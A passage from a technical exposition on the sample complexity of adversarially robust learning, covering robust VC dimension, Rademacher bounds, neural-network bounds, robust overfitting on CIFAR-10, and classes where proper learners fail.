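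Halfspaces can produce every pattern of robust losses on p + 1 positive examples, even when the examples lie in a region much smaller than r. They do this by passing slightly more than r away from some points and slightly less than r away from the others. By the earlier lower bound, robust ERM therefore needs more than (p + 1)/2 examples in the worst case. But the bad halfspaces it may return lie about r away from the data and label every unperturbed input correctly, so only their robust risk is high.

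The smaller count therefore matters for the clean risk and for the number of labels. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, consider a learner that also has plenty of unlabelled inputs. When some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, the number of labelled examples the learner needs is, up to logarithmic factors, the largest number of perturbation sets that the class can label in every way, divided by e. The learner uses the labelled examples to find a classifier with low clean risk, uses that classifier to label the other inputs, and then trains a robust classifier on the result. For halfspaces with R = 1, r = 0.1 and p = 10,000, the labelled sample size then depends on a number that is at most 202, instead of on 10,001. The learner still needs as many unlabelled inputs as ordinary robust learning needs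 labelled examples. If no classifier in the class has zero robust risk, a learner that uses this few labels is guaranteed only a robust risk of about three times the best in the class, plus e.

### Rademacher complexity

Bounds that use the scale of the data usually rely on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random noise. Each of the n examples gets an independent random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each function, we average the product of its value and the sign over the sample. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value, over the random signs, of the largest such average in the set. It is 0 for a single function and 1 for a set of functions with values ±1 that shatters the sample.

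For linear scores a·x, with weights of length at most W and inputs of length at most R, the largest signed average of the scores is W times the length of the signed average of the inputs. When the signs are random, the inputs mostly cancel, so the Rademacher complexity is at most WR/√n, which does not depend on p.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, state the standard bound. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − delta, every function's risk is at most its training loss plus

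2 × (Rademacher complexity of the losses) + 3√( ln(2/delta) / (2n) ).

The 0/1 loss jumps at the boundary, so the ramp loss is used instead. The ramp loss equals 1 when the score y(a·x) is at most zero, falls linearly at rate 1/g as the score rises to g, and equals 0 from there on. The complexity of the losses is therefore at most 1/g times that of the scores.

For halfspaces through the origin with weights of length 1, set g equal to an l2 radius r fixed in advance. The ramp loss is then at least the clean loss and at most the robust loss, so

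clean risk ≤ robust training loss + 2R/(r√n) + 3√( ln(2/delta) / (2n) ).

This bound improves on the clean route with T(d) when p is large. With R = 1, 100,000 examples and delta = 0.05, its two extra terms add up to 0.076 at r = 0.1 and about 0.045 at r = 0.2, in both ten and a million dimensions. This result also qualifies the earlier conclusion that radius zero always gives the tightest bound on clean risk. T(d) does not depend on r, but here a larger radius shrinks the complexity term and raises the training loss, so the best radius balances the two effects.

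### The extra term for robust risk

To bound the robust risk, we apply the same theorem to the score after the adversary's best move, which is y(a·x) − r‖a‖*. Yin and colleagues worked out its Rademacher complexity for l-infinity attacks, and Awasthi and colleagues did so for every lp norm, with a better constant. Both find that it is at most the ordinary complexity plus a term proportional to r, and that neither part of this bound can be improved by more than a constant factor:

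| Adversary's norm | Norm that limits the weights to W | Extra term |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | l2 | rW / (2√n) |
| l-infinity | l2 | rW√p / (2√n) |
| l-infinity | l1 | rW / (2√n) |

The second row contains the input dimension, even though the robust VC dimension equals the ordinary one, because the subtracted term r‖a‖* differs between weight vectors. When the coin tosses give more minus signs than plus signs, a weight vector with a large dual norm gains from the subtraction. Otherwise, we can choose one with a small dual norm. The possible gain is r times the largest dual norm in the class. When the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, its largest value among weights of Euclidean length W is W√p.

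The quantity r√p is the Euclidean distance from the centre of the adversary's box to a corner, so the extra term measures the perturbation in the same units as the inputs. For CIFAR-10 images centred on mid-grey, with W = 1 and r = 8/255, the ordinary bound WR/√n is 0.124 and the extra term is only 0.004, because the images also have large Euclidean norms. For inputs of length at most 1 in 10,000 dimensions and r = 0.1, the extra term is five times the ordinary bound, but r√p is then ten times the maximum input length.

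If every weight vector in the class has the same dual norm, the adversary subtracts the same constant from every score. This constant averages to zero over the random signs, so the extra term is zero. Rescaling a halfspace through the origin does not change its labels, so we can always give the weight vectors the same dual norm, as in the proof that D = p + 1. The term in r thus comes from comparing weight vectors with different dual norms. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a penalty on the weights should use the dual of the adversary's norm, or a norm that keeps the dual norm small.

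For l-infinity attacks this means weights whose absolute values sum to 1. The complexity of the scores is at most M√(2 ln(2p)/n), where M is the largest coordinate of any input. For CIFAR-10, with M = 0.5 and a ramp of width g = 8/255, the robust risk at radius 8/255 is at most the robust training loss at radius 16/255 plus 0.61. The bound is weak but below 1, unlike the VC bound for the same images.

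Both kinds of bound hold at the same time, so one can use whichever is smaller. With 100,000 examples and inputs of length at most 1 in ten dimensions, the Rademacher terms come to 0.65 for a ramp of width 0.01, and the VC bound is 0.10. In 10,000 dimensions, the VC bound exceeds 1, but the Rademacher terms come to 0.076 for a ramp of width 0.1.

Yin and colleagues object that Cullina and colleagues' result does not explain why robust models so often generalise badly in practice. The objection is fair, because equal upper bounds do not imply equal generalisation gaps. But Yin and colleagues' own lower bound concerns the largest gap over the whole class, and a trained classifier may have a smaller gap. In their experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, the gap grew with the input dimension, and an l1 penalty on the weights reduced the adversarial error on new data, as the theory suggests.

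### Errors against the true label at the perturbed point

The usual robust loss compares the classifier's output everywhere in the ball with the label of the original input. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, instead count an error when the classifier disagrees with the true labelling rule at some point of the ball. They call this "exact-in-the-ball" robustness and the usual version "constant-in-the-ball". Under their definition the perfect classifier always has robust risk zero, even for the alternating strips, where a constant classifier has lower robust risk under the usual definition.

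However, the learner cannot compute such a loss from labelled examples, because it would need the true labels of the perturbed points. Suppose every input is 0, with a negative label, the radius is 1, and the true threshold is either 0.5 or 0.8. The sample looks the same in both cases, but 0.6 is positive under the first threshold and negative under the second. If a fair coin flip determines the threshold, the expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/2 at any sample size. Under the usual definition, the classifier that always answers "negative" has robust risk zero here. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that for inputs made of bits, only trivial classes are learnable in this sense from random examples under every distribution, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

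Gourdeau and colleagues therefore give the learner an oracle that checks whether a proposed classifier agrees with the truth throughout the ball around a training input, and supplies a counterexample if it does not. A learner that uses the oracle to reach zero robust training loss then needs, for halfspaces and l2 balls, a number of examples of order

(p³ + ln(1/delta)) / e.

The p³ comes from the method used to bound the VC dimension. The loss now depends on two halfspaces, the true one and the learner's, with 2p + 2 parameters between them. The statement "there exists a z of length at most r that moves x to a point where the two halfspaces disagree" is a formula about real numbers. Quantifier elimination rewrites it without "there exists", as a combination of polynomial inequalities. Eliminating the p coordinates of z may produce as many as 10^(Cp²) inequalities, with degrees up to 10^(C′p),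 for some constants C and C′. A theorem of Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum then bounds the VC dimension by about twice the number of parameters times the logarithm of (number of inequalities × degree). The logarithm is of order p², so the bound is of order p³.

The cubic bound is loose for halfspaces. The shortest suitable perturbation lies in the plane spanned by the two weight vectors, since any movement out of that plane adds length without changing either score. Two numbers therefore describe z, and whether a suitable z exists depends only on the two scores at x, the lengths of the two weight vectors, the angle between them and r. Eliminating the two variables gives a formula whose size does not depend on p. The theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum then bounds the VC dimension by a constant times p, so changing the definition of robustness increases this dimension by at most a constant factor.

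When the two classes are far enough apart that the true label never changes inside a ball, the two definitions coincide. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that the linear bound of Cullina and colleagues then applies. Gourdeau's thesis describes this assumption as reasonable for CIFAR-10, where no small change turns a boat into a dog, but doubtful for MNIST, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8.

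## Neural networks and image classifiers

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds an offset and passes the score through an activation function. The first layer takes the input, such as an image, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. With the sign activation, which outputs 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise, every neuron is a halfspace classifier. Halfspaces keep their VC dimension of p + 1 when an adversary moves inputs within a norm ball, but the published proof that the same holds for networks of halfspaces fails. The bounds that do hold are hundreds of times larger than those for unperturbed inputs. For photographs, even the bounds for unperturbed inputs exceed 1, so most of the evidence about robust image classifiers comes from experiments.

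### Counting label patterns layer by layer

W is the number of weights in a network, including offsets, and L is the number of layers. For example, a sign network with two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and one output neuron has W = 13, because each hidden neuron has two weights and an offset, and the output neuron has three weights and an offset.

A hidden neuron is a halfspace in the plane, with VC dimension 3, so on n inputs it produces at most (2.718n/3)^3 label patterns. The three hidden neurons together produce at most the cube of that number. Now fix one of these joint patterns. The output neuron then sees n fixed points in three dimensions and can label them in at most (2.718n/4)^4 ways, whatever the weights of the hidden neurons. The whole network therefore produces at most

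(2.718n/3)^9 × (2.718n/4)^4

patterns. From n = 79 on, this product is smaller than 2^n, so the network shatters at most 78 points.

Qi and Wilder (2019), in *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, multiply the number of patterns each neuron can produce on n inputs. They find that an arbitrary sign network with W weights can produce at most (2.718n)^W patterns. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives the same product. Setting it equal to 2^n bounds the VC dimension at order W log W, which is at most about 26 million for a million weights.

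Most modern networks use the ReLU activation or a smooth relative of it. A ReLU neuron outputs its score if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. The hidden layer passes on real numbers that change with every small change in its weights, so we can no longer fix its outputs before analysing the next layer. Peter Bartlett, Nick Harvey, Christopher Liaw and Abbas Mehrabian instead fixed which neurons are active (have a positive score) on each input. Once these are fixed, every score is a polynomial in the weights, and a bound similar to the Sauer-Shelah lemma limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can have. The count for each layer involves all the weights up to that layer, so the weights of the first layer enter L times. This gives a VC dimension of order W L log W. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) quotes a lower bound of order W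 L log(W/L), so the upper bound is nearly tight.

### One perturbation for the whole network

Qi and Wilder conclude that the robust VC dimension D of a sign network is also of order W log W. They argue that the adversary changes only the network's input, so only the first layer needs to be corrupted. A corrupted halfspace has the same VC dimension as an ordinary one, so every factor in the product stays the same.

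The problem arises in networks with two hidden neurons. Let the input be the number 0 with label 0, and let the radius be 1. The network outputs 1 if the first hidden neuron is on and the second is off, and 0 otherwise. In network A, the first neuron is on above 0.6 and the second is on above 0.3. The first is never on without the second, so the output is 0 on the whole ball and the robust loss is 0. Network B swaps the two thresholds. An input of 0.5 turns on only the first neuron, so the output and the robust loss are both 1.

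In both A and B, each hidden neuron changes its output within the ball, so its corrupted version outputs the same special symbol at 0. The output neuron also has the same weights in both networks. The patterns of the individual neurons therefore agree although the robust losses differ, so a product of neuron counts does not bound the number of loss patterns. The halfspace theorem does not apply to the output neuron either, because it requires the adversary to have the same convex set of moves at every input, whereas the hidden layer turns the ball into a set of on-off combinations that depends on the weights. This refutes the proof, but the conclusion could still be true.

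The neuron-by-neuron count does give a valid theorem about a more pessimistic loss, in which the adversary may choose a separate perturbation for every neuron. Each neuron is then certainly on, certainly off or undecided, and an undecided neuron may count as on for one neuron of the next layer and off for another. The lowest and highest scores the neuron can have determine its state. Each of these scores is a linear function of at most twice as many numbers as the neuron has weights, so a network has at most (2.718n)^(4W) patterns of these states. The VC dimension of the pessimistic loss is therefore of order W log W.

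The pessimistic loss is never below the robust loss, so a low pessimistic loss on a large enough sample guarantees low robust risk. However, a network can have a high pessimistic loss and still be robust. For example, Network A has robust loss 0 at the input 0, but its pessimistic loss is 1 because separate perturbations can turn on the first hidden neuron and turn off the second.

### Adding the region near the boundary

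The method of Ashtiani and colleagues, already applied to halfspaces, bounds D using d and the VC dimension m of the margin areas. We know d for networks, but m is hard to bound for the same reason as D: an input belongs to the margin area if some permitted perturbation changes its label. Ashtiani and colleagues believe that m is finite for most natural classes and perturbation sets. We still have to prove this for networks, and the argument that proves it also bounds D directly.

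The split is more useful for saving labels, because whether an input lies in the margin area does not depend on its true label. Suppose that some network in the class has zero robust risk. Ashtiani and colleagues' learner takes about d/e labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, and keeps the networks that make no clean errors on them. It then takes about m/e unlabelled inputs and discards every network that has one of them in its margin area. Any survivor has, with high probability, clean risk at most e and margin probability at most e, so its robust risk is at most 2e. For image classifiers this would replace a large number of labelled photographs with unlabelled ones, which are cheap. (The later result of Attias and colleagues can lower the number of labels further for some classes, but not for all.)

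If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, clean risk and margin probability are not enough to identify the one with the lowest robust risk. Ashtiani and colleagues construct two classifiers on seven points, both with clean risk 1/3 and margin probability 1/3. The first makes all its errors inside its own margin area and has robust risk 1/3. The second makes only some of its errors inside its margin area and has robust risk 1/2. On another distribution, the two classifiers' robust risks swap, but their clean risks and margin probabilities stay the same.

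### Writing the adversary out of the formula

The remaining method is quantifier elimination, which removes "there exists a perturbation" from the formula for the robust loss. Gourdeau used it for pairs of halfspaces. For ReLU networks and l-infinity balls, which are boxes, we can eliminate the quantifier by hand.

Let U be the number of hidden neurons, and fix the weights and one labelled example. Each hidden neuron is either active or inactive, and among inputs that produce the same activation pattern, every score is a linear function of the input. If an output score of exactly zero counts as an error, the inputs in the box that produce a given pattern and that the network mislabels form a region with flat sides. The adversary succeeds if at least one of these regions is nonempty.

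A nonempty region of this kind has a corner. At a corner, each of the p coordinates sits at the low end of the box, sits at the high end, or is free, and as many scores are exactly zero as there are free coordinates. That leaves at most 2^U choices of active neurons, 3^p choices for the coordinates and 2^(U+1) choices for the scores. Cramer's rule, the standard formula for solving linear equations, expresses each corner as a ratio of polynomials in the weights and the example. Whether the corner satisfies the other conditions depends on the signs of further polynomials. The robust loss on an example is thus a function of the signs of roughly 2^(2U) × 3^p polynomials. The theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum then gives

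D ≤ 2W (2U + 1.6p + smaller terms),

where the smaller terms are logarithms of U, p and L.

The table shows this calculation for 32 by 32 colour images (p = 3,072) and a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons, which has 307,401 weights.

| Loss | Upper bound on the VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Clean | 6.2 million |
| Robust, any l-infinity radius | 3.1 billion |
| Robust, radius 8/255, from the finite list of eight-bit images | 7.7 billion |

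*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the finite-list bound can be computed for networks, since the number of weights limits d, but that the usual perturbation set is infinite. The corner argument does not require a finite set. Both robust bounds are hundreds of times larger than the clean one, but all three figures are upper bounds, so we cannot tell from them how much of that factor reflects a real difference in generalisation.

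For an l2 ball we use general quantifier elimination, because the corner argument does not apply to a curved surface. We treat the perturbed input and the outputs of the hidden neurons as unknowns, which gives p + U unknowns and a few low-degree polynomial conditions per neuron. The elimination theorem in Gourdeau's thesis then bounds D by a constant times W³ log W. For a single halfspace this is about p³, the same size as Gourdeau's bound for a pair of halfspaces.

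For very large samples, robustness adds almost nothing to these bounds. *On Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Usvyatsov, 2019) uses a theorem from mathematical logic about families of sets defined by a single formula. If the formula avoids functions that oscillate forever, such as sine, the family's growth function increases no faster than about n^W, where W is the number of real parameters in the formula. The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, even those whose VC dimension is of order W² or more. Usvyatsov applies it only to the clean loss, but the formula may contain "there exists", so the theorem also covers the robust loss, with the same W.

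Every network of fixed size with these activation functions therefore has a finite D against l2 and l-infinity balls, and its robust and clean growth functions have the same bound on their exponent. However, for ReLU networks and boxes, the corner argument allows a constant of roughly (2^(2U) × 3^p)^W in front of n^W, so n^W dominates only when the sample size n is larger than 3^p, which has more than 1,400 digits for a small colour image.

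### The bounds on 50,000 photographs

For a halfspace on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound on the gap between training loss and risk was 1.5. For the ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons, the bound is 3.3, the largest value the formula can give, because the network's clean VC bound of 6.2 million is so far above the sample size that the count includes every possible pattern. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take about 7 billion images for the clean loss and nearly 900 billion for the robust loss.

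Counting patterns more precisely cannot make these bounds useful for the networks people train, because those networks can fit any labels. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and trained standard networks to zero training error on them. A class that fits every labelling of a sample of n images has 2^n patterns on it, so a more precise count cannot be smaller.

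Robust fitting requires even richer classes. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* compares classes that can fit every labelling of n inputs with classes that can fit every labelling on the whole ball around each of n well-separated inputs. A well-chosen network class can do the first with a VC dimension of at most order n log n. The second requires a VC dimension of at least order n × p, where p is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, n × p is about 154 million. A uniform bound over any class that can fit every labelling robustly must therefore be useless at sample size n.

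Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network with about n × p weights, up to logarithmic factors, can have zero robust training loss on any n examples of dimension p whose classes lie more than four times the perturbation radius apart. They also prove that this requires at least on the order of √(np) weights, which is about 12,000 for CIFAR-10.

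### The Gaussian model and the gap on CIFAR-10

In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues asked whether robust training needs more data even when ordinary learning is easy. They studied a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is y times a fixed hidden vector plus Gaussian noise. As an illustration, suppose the hidden vector has a million coordinates, each +1 or −1, the noise has standard deviation 20 in each coordinate, and the adversary can change every coordinate by at most 0.5. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a halfspace through the origin.

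| | Weights from 1 example | Weights from 100 examples | The hidden vector itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in favour of the true label | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 400,000 | 45,000 | 20,000 |
| Amount the adversary can subtract | 8,000,000 | 896,000 | 500,000 |
| Clean risk | 0.6% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Robust risk | about 100% | 1% | about 0 |

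One training example is enough for a clean risk below 1%. Each learned weight is almost pure noise, but over a million coordinates the noise largely cancels while the weak signals add up. The adversary can move every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the damage depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, in which the noise does not cancel. To be robust, the learner has to average out the noise in each weight, which takes about 100 examples here.

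In general, the number of examples the robust learner needs is proportional to the squared radius times the squared noise level. One example suffices for clean learning as long as the noise is at most a constant times the fourth root of p, and at that level the robust learner needs on the order of r²√p examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learner does much better, since every learner needs at least order r²√p / log p examples if the hidden vector is random.

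Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in 2026 that, in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs no more samples than clean learning. This is compatible with the result for the Gaussian model, because the worst distributions are already hard for clean learning, whereas the Gaussian model is easy for it. Robust learning can still need many more samples than clean learning on particular distributions.

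Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on real images. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, adversarial training fitted the training set almost perfectly under attack, but accuracy under attack on new images was only about 47%. On MNIST the two accuracies stayed close together. Schmidt and colleagues explained part of the difference with a second model, in which each input coordinate is +1 or −1. Rounding every coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a network that starts by rounding its input needs no extra data to be robust. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a similar thresholding step reduced the amount of data that robust training needed there. Thresholding does not work for colour photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

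### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least get no worse, long after they have fitted the training set. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found in 2020 that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated a standard CIFAR-10 experiment at radius 8/255 and, after each pass through the data, measured the robust test error, which is the share of test images misclassified under attack. It was 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in the training step size. Further training kept lowering the robust training loss, but the robust test error had risen to 51.4% by the end.

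Chance does not explain a rise of this size. The test set has 10,000 images, so by Hoeffding's inequality the measured error of one fixed network is within 0.014 of its true value with probability at least 95%. By the union bound, the measured errors of 200 networks, one for each pass through the data, are all within 0.021 of their true values with the same probability.

Rice and colleagues saw the same effect on four image datasets and under both l2 and l-infinity attacks. Stopping training at the best point matched the gains from nearly all previously published improvements to adversarial training. This changed how researchers read earlier comparisons, since a new method might have looked better only because it overfitted less in a fixed number of training passes.

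Robust overfitting is also evidence against uniform convergence. If training loss and risk were close for every network in the class, a lower training loss could not come with a risk eight points higher. The surrogate loss that Robey and colleagues blame may contribute, but the large gap on CIFAR-10 suggests that the size of the class causes at least part of the effect.

### More data and larger models

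If lack of data causes much of the gap, more data should help. In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from a large web collection to CIFAR-10, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and trained robustly on the combined data. Accuracy under attack rose by more than five percentage points. Their method is close to what the theory of semi-supervised robust learning suggests, although the theory requires the class to contain a perfectly robust classifier, which was not guaranteed in the experiment.

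Later work replaced the collected images with synthetic ones. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues trained on up to 50 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had learned from the CIFAR-10 training set. They reached 70.7% robust accuracy at radius 8/255 under AutoAttack. A year later, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to about 74%. They fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from model size, data quantity and data quality, then chose the combination that used computing power most efficiently.

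Their curves level off near 90%, so more data and computing power of the same kind would not bring robust accuracy to 100%. In a small study, they showed people the attacked images that fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. The attack had changed what some of the images showed, so their original labels no longer fitted. For these images the robust loss penalises the correct answer, as in the example of alternating strips.

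Hanneke and Shaeiri still describe a large gap between robust training loss and robust risk as typical of adversarial training. Their theorem justifies averaging for exact robust ERM, and they suggest that averaging robustly trained models may lead to training methods with a smaller gap. Methods that prove robustness, instead of testing it with attacks, have historically been hard to scale to expressive networks on larger images.

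### What a vacuous bound shows

A bound on the generalisation gap is vacuous if it rules out no possible value. For example, a bound of 1.5 adds no information, because the gap can never exceed 1. A vacuous bound is therefore no evidence that a classifier generalises badly. Ordinary image classifiers have vacuous VC bounds and still do well on new images.

Qi and Wilder suggest that networks may be vulnerable in practice because their training sets are much smaller than the sample complexity. This may be true, but the bound does not support it. An upper bound gives a sample size that is sufficient for every distribution, and a particular distribution may need far fewer examples. Ordinary training uses the same 50,000 images and falls just as far short of the sample size in its own bound. Both bounds are vacuous, so they cannot explain why the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 is about five points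 for ordinary training and about fifty for adversarial training.

Measured gaps, however, limit how small a uniform bound can be. If a trained network has almost no robust training loss and a robust risk near one half, then every valid uniform bound on the gap for its class must be at least about one half at that sample size. Strictly, this applies to the loss under the attack used for both measurements. A better proof could reduce the bound from 3.3 to 0.5, but could reach 0.05 only if it also used a property of the training procedure that rules out this network.

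Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, distinguish the expressive capacity of a whole architecture from the effective complexity of one trained network. In their example, the family of quadratic functions ax² + bx + c includes the straight line x + 1, with a = 0. The VC dimension measures only the capacity of the family. If training tends to pick simple members, a bound based on the trained network can be much smaller than one based on the VC dimension. Yin and colleagues point out that for clean loss, bounds that account for the margin of the trained network tend to follow the measured generalisation gaps.

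### Networks large enough to be robust

Li and colleagues also used the VC dimension to prove that classifying some data robustly requires an exponentially large network, even though a halfspace classifies the same data perfectly when there is no adversary.

To picture their construction in three dimensions, take a horizontal square board with 10 rows of 10 points, then raise the points with label 1 slightly and lower those with label 0 slightly. A horizontal plane at the height of the board separates the classes, however we assign the labels. An adversary that can move each point by slightly less than half the distance between neighbours can push every point back to the level of the board, so height no longer distinguishes the classes. A robust classifier must therefore give each of the 100 positions the label of the point there.

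In p dimensions the board has 10^(p−1) positions. If networks of a given size can be robust for every choice of raised and lowered points, together they produce every labelling of the positions, so their VC dimension is at least 10^(p−1). Li and colleagues extend this to networks that get only 90% of the positions right. They count how many labellings of half the positions must then occur, and the Sauer-Shelah lemma implies a VC dimension of at least 0.05 × 10^(p−1).

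The VC dimension of a network is at most a polynomial in its number of weights, so the number of weights must be exponential in p. If the classes are 2s apart, Li and colleagues' lower bound on the number of weights is of order (1/2s)^((p−1)/6). The 6 appears because they first embed all networks with M weights in one network with about M³ weights, and then use the fact that the VC dimension is at most roughly the square of the number of weights. At a separation of 16/255 and p = 3,072, the bound has more than 600 digits. It holds even with unlimited training data.

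Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than the training algorithms, causes the drop in robust accuracy on new data. The experiments on robust overfitting count against this as a full explanation. In those experiments, the same architecture had eight points lower robust error earlier in training, so it could express a better classifier than the final one. More training images also raised robust accuracy considerably, which would not be expected if the network were simply too small.

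The labels in the construction are also unusually hard, because once the adversary hides the height, the label at one position is unrelated to the labels at its neighbours and the network has to memorise them all. Photographs have more structure, so Li and colleagues also consider data that lie on a curved surface with a small number q of dimensions inside the larger space. A network of size exponential in q instead of p, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, is then large enough, and they prove that a robust network must sometimes be exponentially large in q.

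For MNIST, they cite an estimate that about 10 dimensions describe the 784 pixels. The usual l-infinity radius there is 0.3, so the classes must lie at least 0.6 apart, and their lower bound is of order

(0.6 × √(784/10))^(−5),

which is less than one weight. The theorem therefore does not rule out small robust networks for handwritten digits, and small networks do in fact reach high robust accuracy on them.

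## Classes of VC dimension one where the bound breaks down

For halfspaces, finite lists of perturbations and networks of fixed size, the robust VC dimension D is finite, so with enough data the robust training loss reliably approximates the robust risk. Other classes have an ordinary VC dimension d of 1 but an infinite D. For one of them, every learner that must return a member of the class fails at every sample size, even though the class contains a classifier with zero robust risk.

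### One positive point on a grid

Cullina and colleagues use the integer grid in p dimensions as the input space. The class has one classifier for each grid point, which outputs 1 at that point and 0 everywhere else. No classifier outputs 1 at two different points, so d = 1. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1, an l-infinity radius of 1. In the plane, the ball around a grid point is a three-by-three block of grid points.

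The examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in the plane both have label 0. A classifier has robust loss 1 on such an example exactly when the classifier's positive point lies in the example's block, which means the distance between them is at most 1. The distance in the table is the larger of the two coordinate differences.

| Positive point | Distance to (−1, 1) | Distance to (1, −1) | Robust losses |
|---|---|---|---|
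| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0, 0 |

All four patterns occur, so D is at least 2. In p dimensions, Cullina and colleagues use p examples with label 0, where the i-th example has −1 in coordinate i and 1 in every other coordinate. The positive point can be any of the 2^p points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. In coordinate i, it differs from the i-th example by 1 if its coordinate is 0 and by 2 if its coordinate is 1. In every other coordinate, they differ by at most 1. The loss on the i-th example therefore depends only on the i-th coordinate of the positive point. All 2^p patterns occur, so D is at least p.

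D is still finite here, because a ball contains only 3^p grid points and the bound for finite lists applies. That bound gives D ≤ 20 for p = 10. For p = 100 and 10,000 examples, the resulting bound on the gap between robust training loss and robust risk is 0.32, compared with 0.11 for the clean loss.

The class is also easy to learn with a proper learner, even though uniform convergence on the grid needs many samples in high dimensions. Each classifier answers 1 at a single point, so it has robust loss 1 on every example with label 1. The classifiers' robust risks therefore differ only in how often their positive point falls into the block of an example with label 0. A learner can ignore the data and pick its positive point at random from a huge region of the grid. In the plane, with a million candidate points, its average robust risk is within 9/1,000,000 of the best in the class.

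### A private error for each bit string

Montasser and colleagues build a class on which this trick fails. They place m disjoint balls and label each centre 1. For every string of m bits, they define a classifier that outputs 0 at a few private points and 1 everywhere else. If the i-th bit is 1, the classifier has one private point in the i-th ball. This point is not the centre, and it is not a private point of any other classifier.

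Here is the class for m = 2 on the number line, with radius 1 and centres 0 and 10:

| Bit string | Private points | Robust loss at 0 | Robust loss at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 10.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.7 and 10.7 | 1 | 1 |

The robust loss on the i-th centre is the i-th bit, so the class produces all 2^m patterns of robust losses on the m centres. The class has only 2^m members, so it cannot shatter more than m examples, and therefore D = m.

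The ordinary VC dimension is 1 because the class cannot shatter any two inputs. If one of the inputs is not a private point of any classifier, every classifier outputs 1 on it. If both are private points of the same classifier, that classifier outputs 0 on both and all others output 1 on both, so no classifier gives them different labels. If they are private points of two different classifiers, no classifier outputs 0 on both.

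Each ball must contain 2^(m−1) private points, and a ball of any positive radius contains infinitely many points, even on a line. Therefore, no function of d alone can bound D, even when the perturbation sets are balls of tiny radius.

### Why every proper learner fails

When D is large, robust ERM can fail if it picks badly among the classifiers with the lowest robust training loss. To make every proper learner fail, Montasser and colleagues use 3m balls and keep only the classifiers whose bit strings contain exactly m ones. Each of these classifiers has robust loss 1 on m of the centres. The distribution is uniform over 2m of the centres, and the learner does not know which ones. One classifier makes all its errors in the m balls that the distribution leaves out, so its robust risk is 0.

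The case m = 1 has three balls, A, B and C, and three classifiers, each with a private point in a different ball. If the learner sees one example, the centre of A, it should return the classifier that errs in B or the one that errs in C. The distribution includes exactly one of these two balls, and the learner cannot tell which from the data. The robust risk is therefore 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, and 1/4 on average.

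The same argument works for any m. A sample of m examples contains at most m different centres, and the distribution includes at least half of the centres that are not in the sample. The learner must err on m centres. Even if it makes no errors on the centres it has seen, on average at least m/2 of its errors fall on centres that the distribution includes. Each of these has probability 1/(2m), so the average robust risk is at least 1/4. This is an average over all ways of choosing the 2m centres, so for at least one choice the learner's average robust risk is at least 1/4.

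Montasser and colleagues state that, for every proper learner given m examples, there is a distribution on which its robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This follows from an average robust risk of at least 1/4, because a quantity between 0 and 1 that exceeded 1/8 with probability below 1/7 would average less than 6/7 × 1/8 + 1/7 × 1 = 1/4. The true probability is higher, because errors can occur at only m of the 2m centres. The robust risk is therefore at most 1/2, and the same calculation gives a probability of at least 1/3. For m = 100, a sample contains about 79 different centres, and the robust risk of any proper learner is about 0.27 or more for nearly every choice of the distribution.

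So far the class depends on m, and a learner with many more than m examples would see nearly every centre and succeed. To defeat all sample sizes at once, Montasser and colleagues join the classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each class gets its own block of 3m balls, and its classifiers answer 0 at the centres of all other blocks. The joined class still has d = 1, because every pair of inputs lacks some pattern:

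| Pair of inputs | Missing labels |
|---|---|
| Two centres in the same block | different labels |
| Centres in different blocks | 1 at both |
| Private points of the same classifier | different labels |
| Private points of different classifiers | 0 at both |
| A centre and a private point in the same block | 0 at both |
| A centre and a private point in different blocks | 1 at the centre, 0 at the private point |

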